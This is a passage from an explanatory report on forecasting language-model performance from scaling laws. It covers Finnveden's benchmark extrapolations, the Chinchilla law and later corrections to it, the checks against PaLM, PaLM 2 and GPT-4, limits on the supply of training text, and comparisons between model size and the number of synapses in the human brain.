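He was more confident about practical uses. He expected a near-optimal model to be fairly easy to adapt to customer service, scheduling, routine correspondence, and research chores such as finding citations or summarising papers. He included routine programming, which none of the benchmarks tested, because GPT-3 already wrote code well enough that he expected this skill to improve along with the others. But he thought such a model would probably not be able to automate most human economic activity, and that introducing it where it could do the work might take years.

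Finnveden also compared his results with estimates based on the size of the human brain, but the benchmark forecast does not depend on those estimates. The forecast assumes that developers would only scale up GPT-3 and show it examples in the prompt. He thought that researchers aiming for human-level performance on short language tasks might find a much cheaper way within a few years, so he considered his estimate of the required model size slightly more likely to be too high than too low.

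## The Chinchilla law and the checks against PaLM, PaLM 2 and GPT-4

Branwen and Finnveden both relied on OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, which put most of any extra compute into model size. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Their formula, the Chinchilla law, is named after the model DeepMind trained to test it. It changed estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss, and Finnveden later used it to redraw his forecast, which he compared with newer models.

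### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of these models had over 500 million parameters, while many of those in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. The researchers used three methods to estimate how a developer should divide a compute budget between model size and training data.

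In one approach, Hoffmann et al. trained each model size four times, for different lengths of time, and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best run's model size and number of training tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

In another method, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6×10¹⁸ and 3×10²¹ FLOP and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small cannot learn enough from its text, and one that is too large runs out of compute before it has been trained on enough text, so loss is lowest at a size in between. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best size. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.51. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in these parabola fits.

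Finally, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the estimated irreducible loss in nats per token. The next term is the extra loss caused by a limited number of parameters, and the last is the extra loss caused by limited training. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

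1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00 nats

Four-fifths of GPT-3's reducible loss therefore came from training on too little text. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94.

To find the best split, a developer minimises L while keeping 6ND fixed. At the minimum, a 1% increase in model size lowers the loss by exactly as much as the matching 1% cut in tokens raises it:

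0.34 × 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

With unrounded constants, N grows as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54. In all three methods, D grows much faster with compute than under the 2020 rule, where N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already used 5.76×10²³ FLOP to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For that much compute, the three methods gave an optimal model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. The 2020 rule would have given about 800 billion.

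Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model at the upper end of their range, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 nats for Chinchilla (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded) and 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla also takes much less compute to run, because it has a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, although its predicted loss was only 0.05 nats lower. Its zero-shot accuracy on LAMBADA was 77.4%, against 74.5% for Gopher and 76.2% for GPT-3. On HellaSwag it scored 80.8%, against 79.2% for Gopher. The gain was much larger on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

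Chinchilla also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, the text collection that GPT-Neo's developers used. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher is a strong test of the advice to train smaller models on more data, since the two models used the same compute and nearly the same design. It is a weaker test of the exact formula, because these were DeepMind's only comparable runs at that scale, and a range of model sizes around 70 billion parameters would probably also have beaten Gopher with the same compute.

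### Why the 2020 split was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the parameters, and developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. They measured the loss of shorter runs partway through this schedule, when the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it needed to be.

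*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by reproducing the 2020 result and then changing one part of the method at a time. It used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay.

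| Change to the method | Exponent for model size | Best number of tokens per parameter, over the budgets tested |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020 method) | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

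The starting value of 0.84 is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before correcting for batch size, which lowered it to 0.73.

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted model size. The omission makes little difference for a large model, but Porian and colleagues found that it understated the size of their smallest models by about 90%.

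The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 runs it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size, which was longer than the best training run for many small models. Those models needed extra tokens to finish the warm-up, so the efficient amount of text looked too high at small scales and seemed to grow too slowly as scale increased.

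The remaining gap came mostly from the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. With half a million tokens per batch, a small model's best run contained only a few hundred updates. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one other setting separately for each model brought the exponent to 0.50.

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run lowered the loss but hardly changed the best split of compute between model size and data. Porian and colleagues reached the Chinchilla exponent with a constant learning rate, which is good evidence against DeepMind's explanation.

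Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They started from the Chinchilla law, excluded token and position embeddings from the parameter count, as Kaplan and colleagues did, and simulated models in the size range of the 2020 study. The simulated exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, close to the 2020 value of 0.73.

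They checked this by training five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding tables. Their analysis doesn't cover the long warm-up. Porian and colleagues, who used about 1,000 times as much compute, agree that the counting method was a major cause.

All of these problems shrink as models grow. They distorted the 2020 data for small models, which tilted the fitted line, and forecasters extended that line to scales where the problems hardly mattered.

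### Errors in the Chinchilla formula

The published formula itself has mistakes. At Chinchilla's compute, it gives an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, which the other two methods supported. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI, traced the inconsistency to the fitting procedure.

DeepMind had not released its data, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the results of 240 runs from a graph in the paper. The position of each point gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. Fitting the same type of formula to these points produced

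L = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

They found two errors in the original paper. It rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program that fitted the constants also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the second error.

The early stop also explains why the original paper reported such a narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

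| | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Predicted loss of GPT-3 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Share of GPT-3's reducible loss caused by limited text | 80% | 69% |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute | about 70 | about 20 |

The two formulas give almost the same loss for GPT-3, but in the corrected one, more of that loss is irreducible and less comes from a lack of training text.

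The corrected constants are still uncertain. The colours in the graph show the loss only to within about 0.01 nats, and Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs that fitted badly. The standard error of the irreducible loss is 0.03 nats, and the formula predicts that a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP has only 0.04 nats of reducible loss. An error in the irreducible loss could therefore be nearly as large as the quantity a forecaster wants to extrapolate.

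The form of the equation may also matter. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla law with a newer one that combines Chinchilla-style exponents with Kaplan and colleagues' way of linking model size and data. When fitted to a full grid of training runs, the two laws had similar errors in distant extrapolations, at 2.46 and 2.32. With only an L-shaped selection of those runs, the Chinchilla law had an error of 9.82, compared with 1.57 for the newer law.

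### A curve with a floor

The 2020 compute law has no irreducible loss, so it predicts that loss will keep falling towards zero. The Chinchilla law levels off. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post written two months after the Chinchilla paper, put both laws in terms of compute alone:

2020 law: L = 26.387 ÷ C^0.05

Chinchilla law: L = 1.69 + 514.5 ÷ C^0.156 + 560.2 ÷ C^0.1512

Here C is in FLOP. The next table applies these formulas at four levels of compute.

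| Training compute (FLOP) | 2020 law (nats) | Chinchilla law (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.18 | 1.77 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.83 | 1.72 |

The two laws give nearly the same loss at 10²¹ FLOP, a scale researchers could test in 2020, but diverge quickly at larger scales. A model would need a little under 10³⁰ FLOP to reach Branwen's human threshold of 0.86 nats under the 2020 law, and could not reach it at any scale under the Chinchilla law.

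That comparison is only rough, because OpenAI and DeepMind used different text and tokenisers. In a discussion below his 2022 post, Finnveden called the two losses "pretty incomparable" and was surprised that the floor was as high as 1.69. The shapes of the curves are easier to compare than their levels.

Pearce and Song showed why small experiments could not settle whether the loss curve has a floor. They used the Chinchilla law to generate losses for models of the sizes studied in 2020, left token embeddings out of the parameter counts, and fitted a power law with no floor. The fit was good, and its exponent of 0.066 to 0.069 was not far from the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for their raw results. A curve with a floor can therefore look like a straight line on log-log axes if the models are small enough.

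Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor fitted their tuned runs and predicted the loss of larger ones. They tested it on a 901-million-parameter model trained with about 8×10¹⁹ FLOP, whose loss of 2.943 nats fell on the predicted curve. This is a real test, but the model used about one seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, so the result gives little evidence about where the floor is.

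The fitted floor may also be too high. It equals about 0.61 bits per character, above the top of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' range for web text (0.48). Differences between the texts could explain some of the gap. The constant in the Chinchilla law could also include loss from patterns that small models cannot learn but larger ones can.

Under the corrected Chinchilla law, no amount of compute can halve the total loss of a model like Chinchilla, because the floor is more than half of that loss. Halving the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, takes about 50 times the compute.

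### What happened to the crossover

The contradiction between the 2020 compute law and data law cannot arise in the Chinchilla law, because both curves come from a single formula. For any amount of text, the lowest possible loss is the floor plus the data term. A real model's loss always exceeds this minimum by the term for its limited size.

Henighan and colleagues correctly predicted that the curve would bend and that text would become more important. But they expected a change of regime near 10¹² parameters, whereas the Chinchilla law bends gradually, and the best split of compute between parameters and text is roughly the same at every scale. Developers had been using too little text long before their models reached that size.

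The discovery showed that existing models had been trained inefficiently, so progress would take less compute than a forecaster would expect from the 2020 rule. How much less depends on the forecast. The following table uses the corrected formula to compare three ways of allocating 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. The last column shows how much of that compute a developer using the best split would need to reach the same loss.

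| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Loss (nats) | Compute needed with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 scaled up by the 2020 rule | 27 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 1.894 | 10% |
| Finnveden's 2020 forecast | 9 trillion | 6 trillion | 1.876 | 43% |
| Best split | 1.8 trillion | 29 trillion | 1.868 | 100% |

The saving is tenfold compared with the 2020 rule, but little more than twofold compared with Finnveden's forecast, because he had already assumed that developers would shift towards data after the crossover.

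A commenter on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* had suggested a much larger effect. By overlaying two graphs, the commenter estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously required 10²⁷. Finnveden replied that the commenter had ignored the shift towards data already included in his forecast. He agreed that benchmark forecasts should move earlier, but did not calculate by how much. Forecasts that start from a brain-sized number of parameters, however, move later because each parameter now requires more text.

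### The supply of text

Equal growth of model size and data requires enormous amounts of text. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates for compute-optimal models are below.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.2×10²² | 205 billion |
| 175 billion (GPT-3's size) | 3.9×10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.3×10²⁶ | 21 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.3×10²⁸ | 216 trillion |

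To be compute-optimal, a model of GPT-3's size should train on about 12 times as much text as GPT-3 did. Finnveden's 2020 estimate of the text developers could collect starts at a little over 10 trillion tokens, about half of what a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs.

The published constants overstated how much text large models need. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* notes that a popular blog post used them to argue that developers were running out of data. At 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, the unrounded original constants call for about 73 trillion tokens, and the corrected ones for 29 trillion. The correction postpones the data limit but does not remove it, because the need for text still grows roughly with the square root of compute.

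Developers often use more text than the law recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the training loss on a fixed budget. A developer who expects many users may accept a slightly higher loss and train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less to run.

The obvious response to a shortage of text is to repeat it, but the Chinchilla law doesn't cover repetition. None of DeepMind's runs completed a full pass through the available data, so D in the formula stands for new tokens. If a developer has 10 trillion tokens and trains on them ten times, a forecaster who enters 100 trillion for D is assuming that the tenth pass is as useful as the first.

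Repeating data may also change the best split of compute between model size and data. The Chinese company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 for model size on OpenWebText2, whereas Porian and colleagues found 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek had repeated the text, since the dataset contains only about 30 billion tokens. If a model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one, it makes sense to use more of the compute on model size, but they did not test this explanation in a controlled experiment.

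A commenter on the forum post *On AI Scaling* estimates how much data developers might need by 2028. By this estimate, a training run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP on a $150 billion computing system would process 2,500 trillion tokens, perhaps 80 trillion distinct tokens repeated 30 times. The model would use only a small share of its parameters on each token, which raises the best ratio of tokens to active parameters. For a dense model trained with the same compute, the optimum under the corrected Chinchilla law is about 340 trillion tokens, still more than four times the 80 trillion distinct tokens assumed.

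These figures are one person's rough estimates, but they show how far a run of that size would be outside the conditions under which DeepMind fitted the law. The largest model DeepMind trained to fit it had 16 billion parameters, and none of the runs repeated any text.

### PaLM and the 2020 trend lines

Finnveden first checked his forecast in April 2022, shortly after Google published results for PaLM. The model has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Training took 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute. Its ratio of only 1.4 tokens per parameter followed the 2020 rule rather than the Chinchilla law.

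Google did not publish a loss that he could compare with GPT-3's, so he used OpenAI's scaling laws to estimate PaLM's position on his graph from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. He did not change the S-curves, which he had fitted only to the GPT-3 models.

PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE. It also improved a lot on ANLI, though Finnveden thought this was not too surprising if scores follow an S-curve. It was on trend for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, and below trend for question answering, Winograd tasks, and the category that includes LAMBADA and HellaSwag.

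These differences cancelled out, so the average fell on the trend line. Finnveden did not consider this strong evidence, because he thought the equal weighting of the categories was arbitrary.

He also thought the result might be worse than it looked. Two years had passed since GPT-3, and Google said it had improved its methods. If better methods made PaLM equivalent to a larger model built with 2020 methods, PaLM should have scored above a trend based only on size and data.

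### Moving the forecast to the Chinchilla law

In 2023, Finnveden replaced the horizontal axis of his graph with the reducible loss from the published Chinchilla formula:

reducible loss = 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The original forecast extended the total loss to values that real models probably could not reach. Using reducible loss avoided this problem, because reducible loss can keep halving without ever reaching zero, so the new axis could continue indefinitely. He labelled the axis with the size, data and compute of a compute-optimal model with the same reducible loss.

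For PaLM, Finnveden put the numbers of parameters and tokens directly into the Chinchilla formula. The GPT-3 models needed more care because the formula assumes that a model benefits fully from its training text. He suspected that the small GPT-3 models had not benefited fully from their 300 billion tokens, because OpenAI had trained them with poorly suited settings.

He therefore took the loss OpenAI had reported for each GPT-3 model and used the 2020 laws to find the smallest number of parameters and tokens that would produce it. He then put those numbers into the Chinchilla formula. This assumes that the 2020 laws correctly described OpenAI's training, and that OpenAI and DeepMind were about equally good at training models when both used the 2020 split.

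For the smallest GPT-3 model, the equivalent compute differs by a factor of about four between this method and direct use of the formula. The two agree near 3×10²¹ FLOP and differ by a factor of about 1.6 for GPT-3 itself.

The conversion predicted faster progress even with no new models on the graph. The GPT-3 models and PaLM had been trained inefficiently, and a future developer could reach the same loss with less compute.

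The graph used the published constants, which contained errors that Besiroglu and colleagues did not identify until the following year. Under the published formula, a compute-optimal developer could match PaLM's loss with about 7×10²³ FLOP, but the corrected formula gives about 1.5×10²⁴. Finnveden's conversion therefore overstated PaLM's inefficiency by a factor of about two, which would have made his forecast of progress slightly too fast.

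### PaLM 2 and its two compute estimates

Google did not disclose the size of PaLM 2, but CNBC reported leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. This works out to about 7.3×10²⁴ FLOP and roughly 11 tokens per parameter. That is fewer tokens per parameter than under the Chinchilla rule, so Finnveden could not simply treat the model as compute-optimal.

He used two bounds for its equivalent compute, 3.9×10²⁴ and 1.4×10²⁵ FLOP. The lower bound matches a compute-optimal model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which would have 180 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The upper bound matches a compute-optimal model with 340 billion parameters, which would need 6.8 trillion tokens.

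Google reported PaLM 2's scores with a single example in the prompt (one-shot), so Finnveden redrew the trend using one-shot scores for GPT-3 and PaLM. PaLM 2's average was slightly above the trend at the lower compute estimate and slightly below it at the higher one. The pattern across categories was much the same as for PaLM.

The result is consistent with the forecast but could hardly have contradicted it, because the model's compute was so uncertain that the model could have fallen on either side of the line. PaLM 2's results also resembled PaLM's, so they added less independent evidence than results from another developer's model would have.

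### GPT-4 on four benchmarks

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training data either. Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2×10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times GPT-3's compute, and assumed that GPT-4 was as good as a compute-optimal model trained with that much compute. OpenAI had published scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in his forecast.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 compared with the trend |
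|---|---|---|
| ARC (the harder of its two sets) | School science questions with several possible answers | Above |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most sensible continuation | On trend |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Below |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | Below |

GPT-4's average was on trend, which Finnveden found slightly disappointing, as he had with PaLM. GPT-4 benefited from three years of better methods and from additional training after the next-token stage, so he would have expected it to do better than the compute estimate alone implied.

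He preferred the graph based on GPT-3 and PaLM, which covered all the benchmarks, to the one that included GPT-4. From it he made a new estimate that models would need about one order of magnitude more compute to reach an average normalised score of 90%, and about three orders more to reach 95%. Counting from GPT-4's estimated compute, these are 2×10²⁶ and 2×10²⁸ FLOP, or about 600 and 60,000 times GPT-3's compute.

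That roughly matches his 2020 range of 1,000 to a million times. The two estimates agree partly because both use S-curves with guessed maximum scores, fitted largely to the same GPT-3 models.

The new estimate also shows why GPT-4's results are weak confirmation. If going from 90% to 95% takes 100 times the compute, a tenfold error in the estimate of GPT-4's compute changes the predicted score by only two or three points. Many different forecasts would have predicted similar GPT-4 scores on tests that earlier models had nearly mastered. On HellaSwag, for example, OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4, and people score 95.6%.

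A test with scores in the middle of its range would have distinguished the forecasts better, but of these four only DROP still left much room for improvement, and GPT-4 scored below the trend on it. Each line on the GPT-4 graph was also based on a single benchmark instead of a category average, so a quirk of one test could move it noticeably. Finnveden described the comparison as very noisy.

One reader recommended replacing the S-curves with a power law whose slope can change at certain points. Finnveden thought a practical version might be to fit a separate line to scores above about 50%. If that is right, the estimates for 90% and 95% depend on the few models that had scored above 50%, and most of the GPT-3 results provide little information about them.

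After checking PaLM in 2022, Finnveden said he expected newer and much harder tests, such as MMLU and BIG-bench, to be more informative than the benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper.

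## The comparison with the size of the human brain

Finnveden's 2020 graph of benchmark scores included two markers based on the human brain. One showed a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals. The other showed how large a model might have to be to transform the economy, estimated from the amount of computing the brain does. Both markers were close to the point where the average score neared its maximum. If that was more than a coincidence, forecasters could use the size of the brain as the threshold for human-level performance, without measuring human loss or guessing the highest possible score on each benchmark.

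### Synapses as parameters

The simpler estimate treats each synapse as one parameter. A synapse's strength determines how much one cell influences the next, and it changes as a person learns. Similarly, a parameter in a neural network is a number that multiplies a signal, and training adjusts it. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* uses a figure of about 2×10¹⁴ synapses. A model with that many parameters would be about 1,100 times the size of GPT-3.

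### From the brain's computing to a model's size

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) reached the other estimate through a longer argument. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and started from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a companion study by a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith.

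Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the brain's computing power. The one he trusted most multiplies the number of synapses in the brain (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵), the signals that cross each synapse per second (0.1 to 1), and the FLOP needed to reproduce each signal's effect (1 to 100). This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He gave less weight to scaling up from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina. A third method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. He only touched on the fourth, which is based on how much information moves around the brain.

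He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. Both figures assume the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. The minimum could be lower, because there may be ways to do what the brain does with much less computation.

Cotra assumed that a model thinking at human speed would use 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times Carlsmith's figure, because network designs in 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain. To convert this into a number of parameters, she needed to know how much computing a network does per parameter each second. Typical networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She expected a human-speed model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second, because synapses carry a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak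 and read a few words a second, and human reaction times are 0.1 to 0.25 seconds.

Together these give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra settled on a ratio of about 30, towards the upper end, because developers would want fewer parameters in order to need less data. Her median is then

10¹⁵ × 10 ÷ 30 ≈ 3×10¹⁴ parameters

Finnveden quotes an 80% range of 3×10¹¹ to 10¹⁸ from Cotra's model. Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*.

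The synapse count and Cotra's median share an input, so they confirm each other less than they appear to. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second works out to 5 FLOP per second for each of 2×10¹⁴ synapses. Cotra's calculation multiplies this by 10 and divides by 30, which gives 1.7 parameters per synapse, so it amounts to counting synapses and nearly doubling the result. A forecaster who distrusts the synapse analogy has little reason to find Cotra's calculation more convincing.

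### Effective horizon length

A model's size doesn't determine its training compute, because some tasks take much more experience to learn than others. Cotra used this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per second of thinking, and P is the number of parameters. A model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points, where K and α are estimated from scaling laws. H is the effective horizon length, the average number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

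For GPT-3 the horizon is one token, which takes a person about a quarter of a second to read. Training on a strategy whose results appear only after several days would have a horizon about a million times longer. Customer service calls last a few minutes, but Cotra expected their horizon to be much shorter. Much of the training would go into producing sensible English, where feedback comes at nearly every token, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. But natural selection may have shaped some human abilities through their effects over many years, and training a model to have them might require equally delayed feedback.

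Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates of training compute run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon. Even the lowest is equivalent to 32 million years of thinking at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

The comparison with benchmarks depends on this model's further assumption that the required number of parameters is the same for every horizon, so longer tasks need more data but not a larger network. If that is right, the size at which a model matches people on one-token tasks is also the size it needs for planning or research, and researchers can find it with inexpensive tests.

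Finnveden was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent quantity. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that horizon length is quite hard to use for predicting training compute, but may still be useful for qualitative insights. Modern training makes the definition harder to apply because a developer can spend most of the compute on next-token prediction and a small part on long tasks. The average horizon is then short even if the finished model works on projects that last for hours.

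### The claim of agreement

Finnveden's formula makes training compute grow as model size to the power 1.74. For a model with one parameter per synapse:

2×10¹⁴ ÷ 1.75×10¹¹ ≈ 1,100 times the size of GPT-3

1,100^1.74 ≈ 200,000 times the compute of GPT-3

That is 5.3 orders of magnitude, near the middle of the range of 5 to 6 that he thought would probably be needed for near-optimal benchmark scores. Cotra's median of 3×10¹⁴ parameters gives about 400,000 times GPT-3's compute, or 5.6 orders of magnitude, which is also in that range.

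Finnveden described this as "some evidence for the median being roughly right". Kokotajlo went further in his 2021 essay about computers a trillion times faster. He thought it seemed to confirm a general impression that GPT models would reach human-level performance around the time they reached the size of the brain.

Finnveden was cautious about the comparison because the benchmarks covered a small fraction of all short tasks, and researchers would keep replacing them with harder ones. The benchmarks also tested only language, while the brain handles vision, hearing and movement. If language used a fraction f of the brain, a model that could do every short task might need to be 1/f times as large as one that could only handle text. He doubted that this correction was fair, because a text-only model could still be very capable. A better comparison might be between the parts of the brain that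 process language and those that plan and invent, but he had no idea which were larger.

### How easily the numbers could have matched

A range from 3×10¹¹ to 10¹⁸ parameters covers 6.5 orders of magnitude. In Finnveden's formula, this corresponds to a range from about 3 times to about 600 billion times GPT-3's compute. Almost any benchmark forecast that someone might have published in 2020 would have fallen within that range.

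The match with the median is more striking, since the median is a single number, but the match depends on comparing brain size with near-optimal scores. On the rough S-curve for HellaSwag, a model matches people at 70 times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden's formula gives such a model about 2 trillion parameters, or one for every 100 synapses. A model that scores 99% has about 65 trillion, a third of the number of synapses. If Finnveden had used the human score instead of a nearly perfect one, models would have been projected to match people on this benchmark long before they reached the size of the brain.

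Next-token prediction gives an even larger mismatch, although its horizon is exactly one token. In the experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-Neo-125M beat all 60 human players with fewer than a millionth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. A defender of the brain comparison can reasonably object that people never trained for this odd task and that matching them at it shouldn't count as "human-equivalent". But that leaves the forecaster to choose which task counts, and models reach human performance at very different sizes on different tasks.

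### What the Chinchilla law did to the match

The agreement also depended on the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and text. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 2×10¹⁴ parameters needs 4×10¹⁵ tokens. Training it takes

6 × 2×10¹⁴ × 4×10¹⁵ ≈ 5×10³⁰ FLOP

This is about 70 times as much compute as Finnveden's formula gives and 15 million times as much as GPT-3 used, well above his range for near-optimal scores. The table compares the two rules at four levels of compute.

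| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters, Finnveden's 2020 formula | Parameters, 20 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10²⁵ (Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4) | 1.9 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
| 3×10²⁸ (bottom of Finnveden's range) | 130 trillion | 16 trillion |
| 3×10²⁹ (top of Finnveden's range) | 480 trillion | 50 trillion |
| 5×10³⁰ | 2,400 trillion | 200 trillion |

Under the 2020 formula, Finnveden's range of compute included the amount needed to train a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. With the Chinchilla ratio, the same compute trains a model with between a thirteenth and a quarter as many parameters. That gap is not huge for estimates this rough, and it might still count as approximate agreement if the rest of the forecast had held up.

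GPT-4 is harder to reconcile with this comparison because it was already near the top of several of Finnveden's tests and had almost matched people on HellaSwag. A compute-optimal model trained with GPT-4's estimated compute would have about 4×10¹¹ parameters, or one for every 500 synapses. If unofficial reports that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters are right, the ratio is about one for every 110 synapses, which is still far from a match.

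The comparison depends on what these scores measure. If they measure human-level performance on short tasks, Cotra's median is far too high for such tasks, because models got close to that level at a small fraction of brain size. If they measure something easier, their agreement with brain size in 2020 was never good evidence for her median. Finnveden leaned towards the second view, since he thought near-optimal scores would somewhat understate the difficulty of matching people on short tasks.

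Either way, the agreement is no longer evidence about how large a human-level model must be. Cotra's median could still be right for a model that can transform the economy, because GPT-4 plainly could not do that. Her 80% range isn't contradicted either, since even 4×10¹¹ parameters is just inside it.

### Whether a synapse is a parameter

A parameter both stores information and takes part in calculations, but a synapse may do much more of one than the other. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) estimated that an adult brain's 100 trillion synapses store only about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 0.001 bits each. He assumed that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities. He thought this knowledge would compress to about 10 billion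 bits, and multiplied by ten for the whole cortex. As a check, storing 100 bits every second for 25 years comes to nearly the same total.

The brain might use so many synapses for so little information because it can't move stored information as a computer can. If 1,000 calculations need the same fact, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to supply it. In the part of the cortex that first processes vision, for example, hundreds of thousands of small patches probably each learn separately to detect edges, whereas many image-recognition networks learn this once and apply it across the whole image.

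In 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to about a trillion bits after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion bits would still fit into about 60 billion parameters, about a third of GPT-3's size.

A network of 60 billion parameters might still be unable to learn what a person learns. Byrnes also conceded that he had confused the information a brain holds with its capacity to hold information. A learner may need far more capacity than it ends up using, because it has to keep track of many possible explanations before it knows which are right. Similarly, training a large neural network and then compressing it often works better than training a small one from the start. A synapse may also be equivalent to more than one parameter, since its effect depends on its recent activity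 and chemical surroundings as well as its strength. These arguments leave the conversion rate uncertain by orders of magnitude in both directions.

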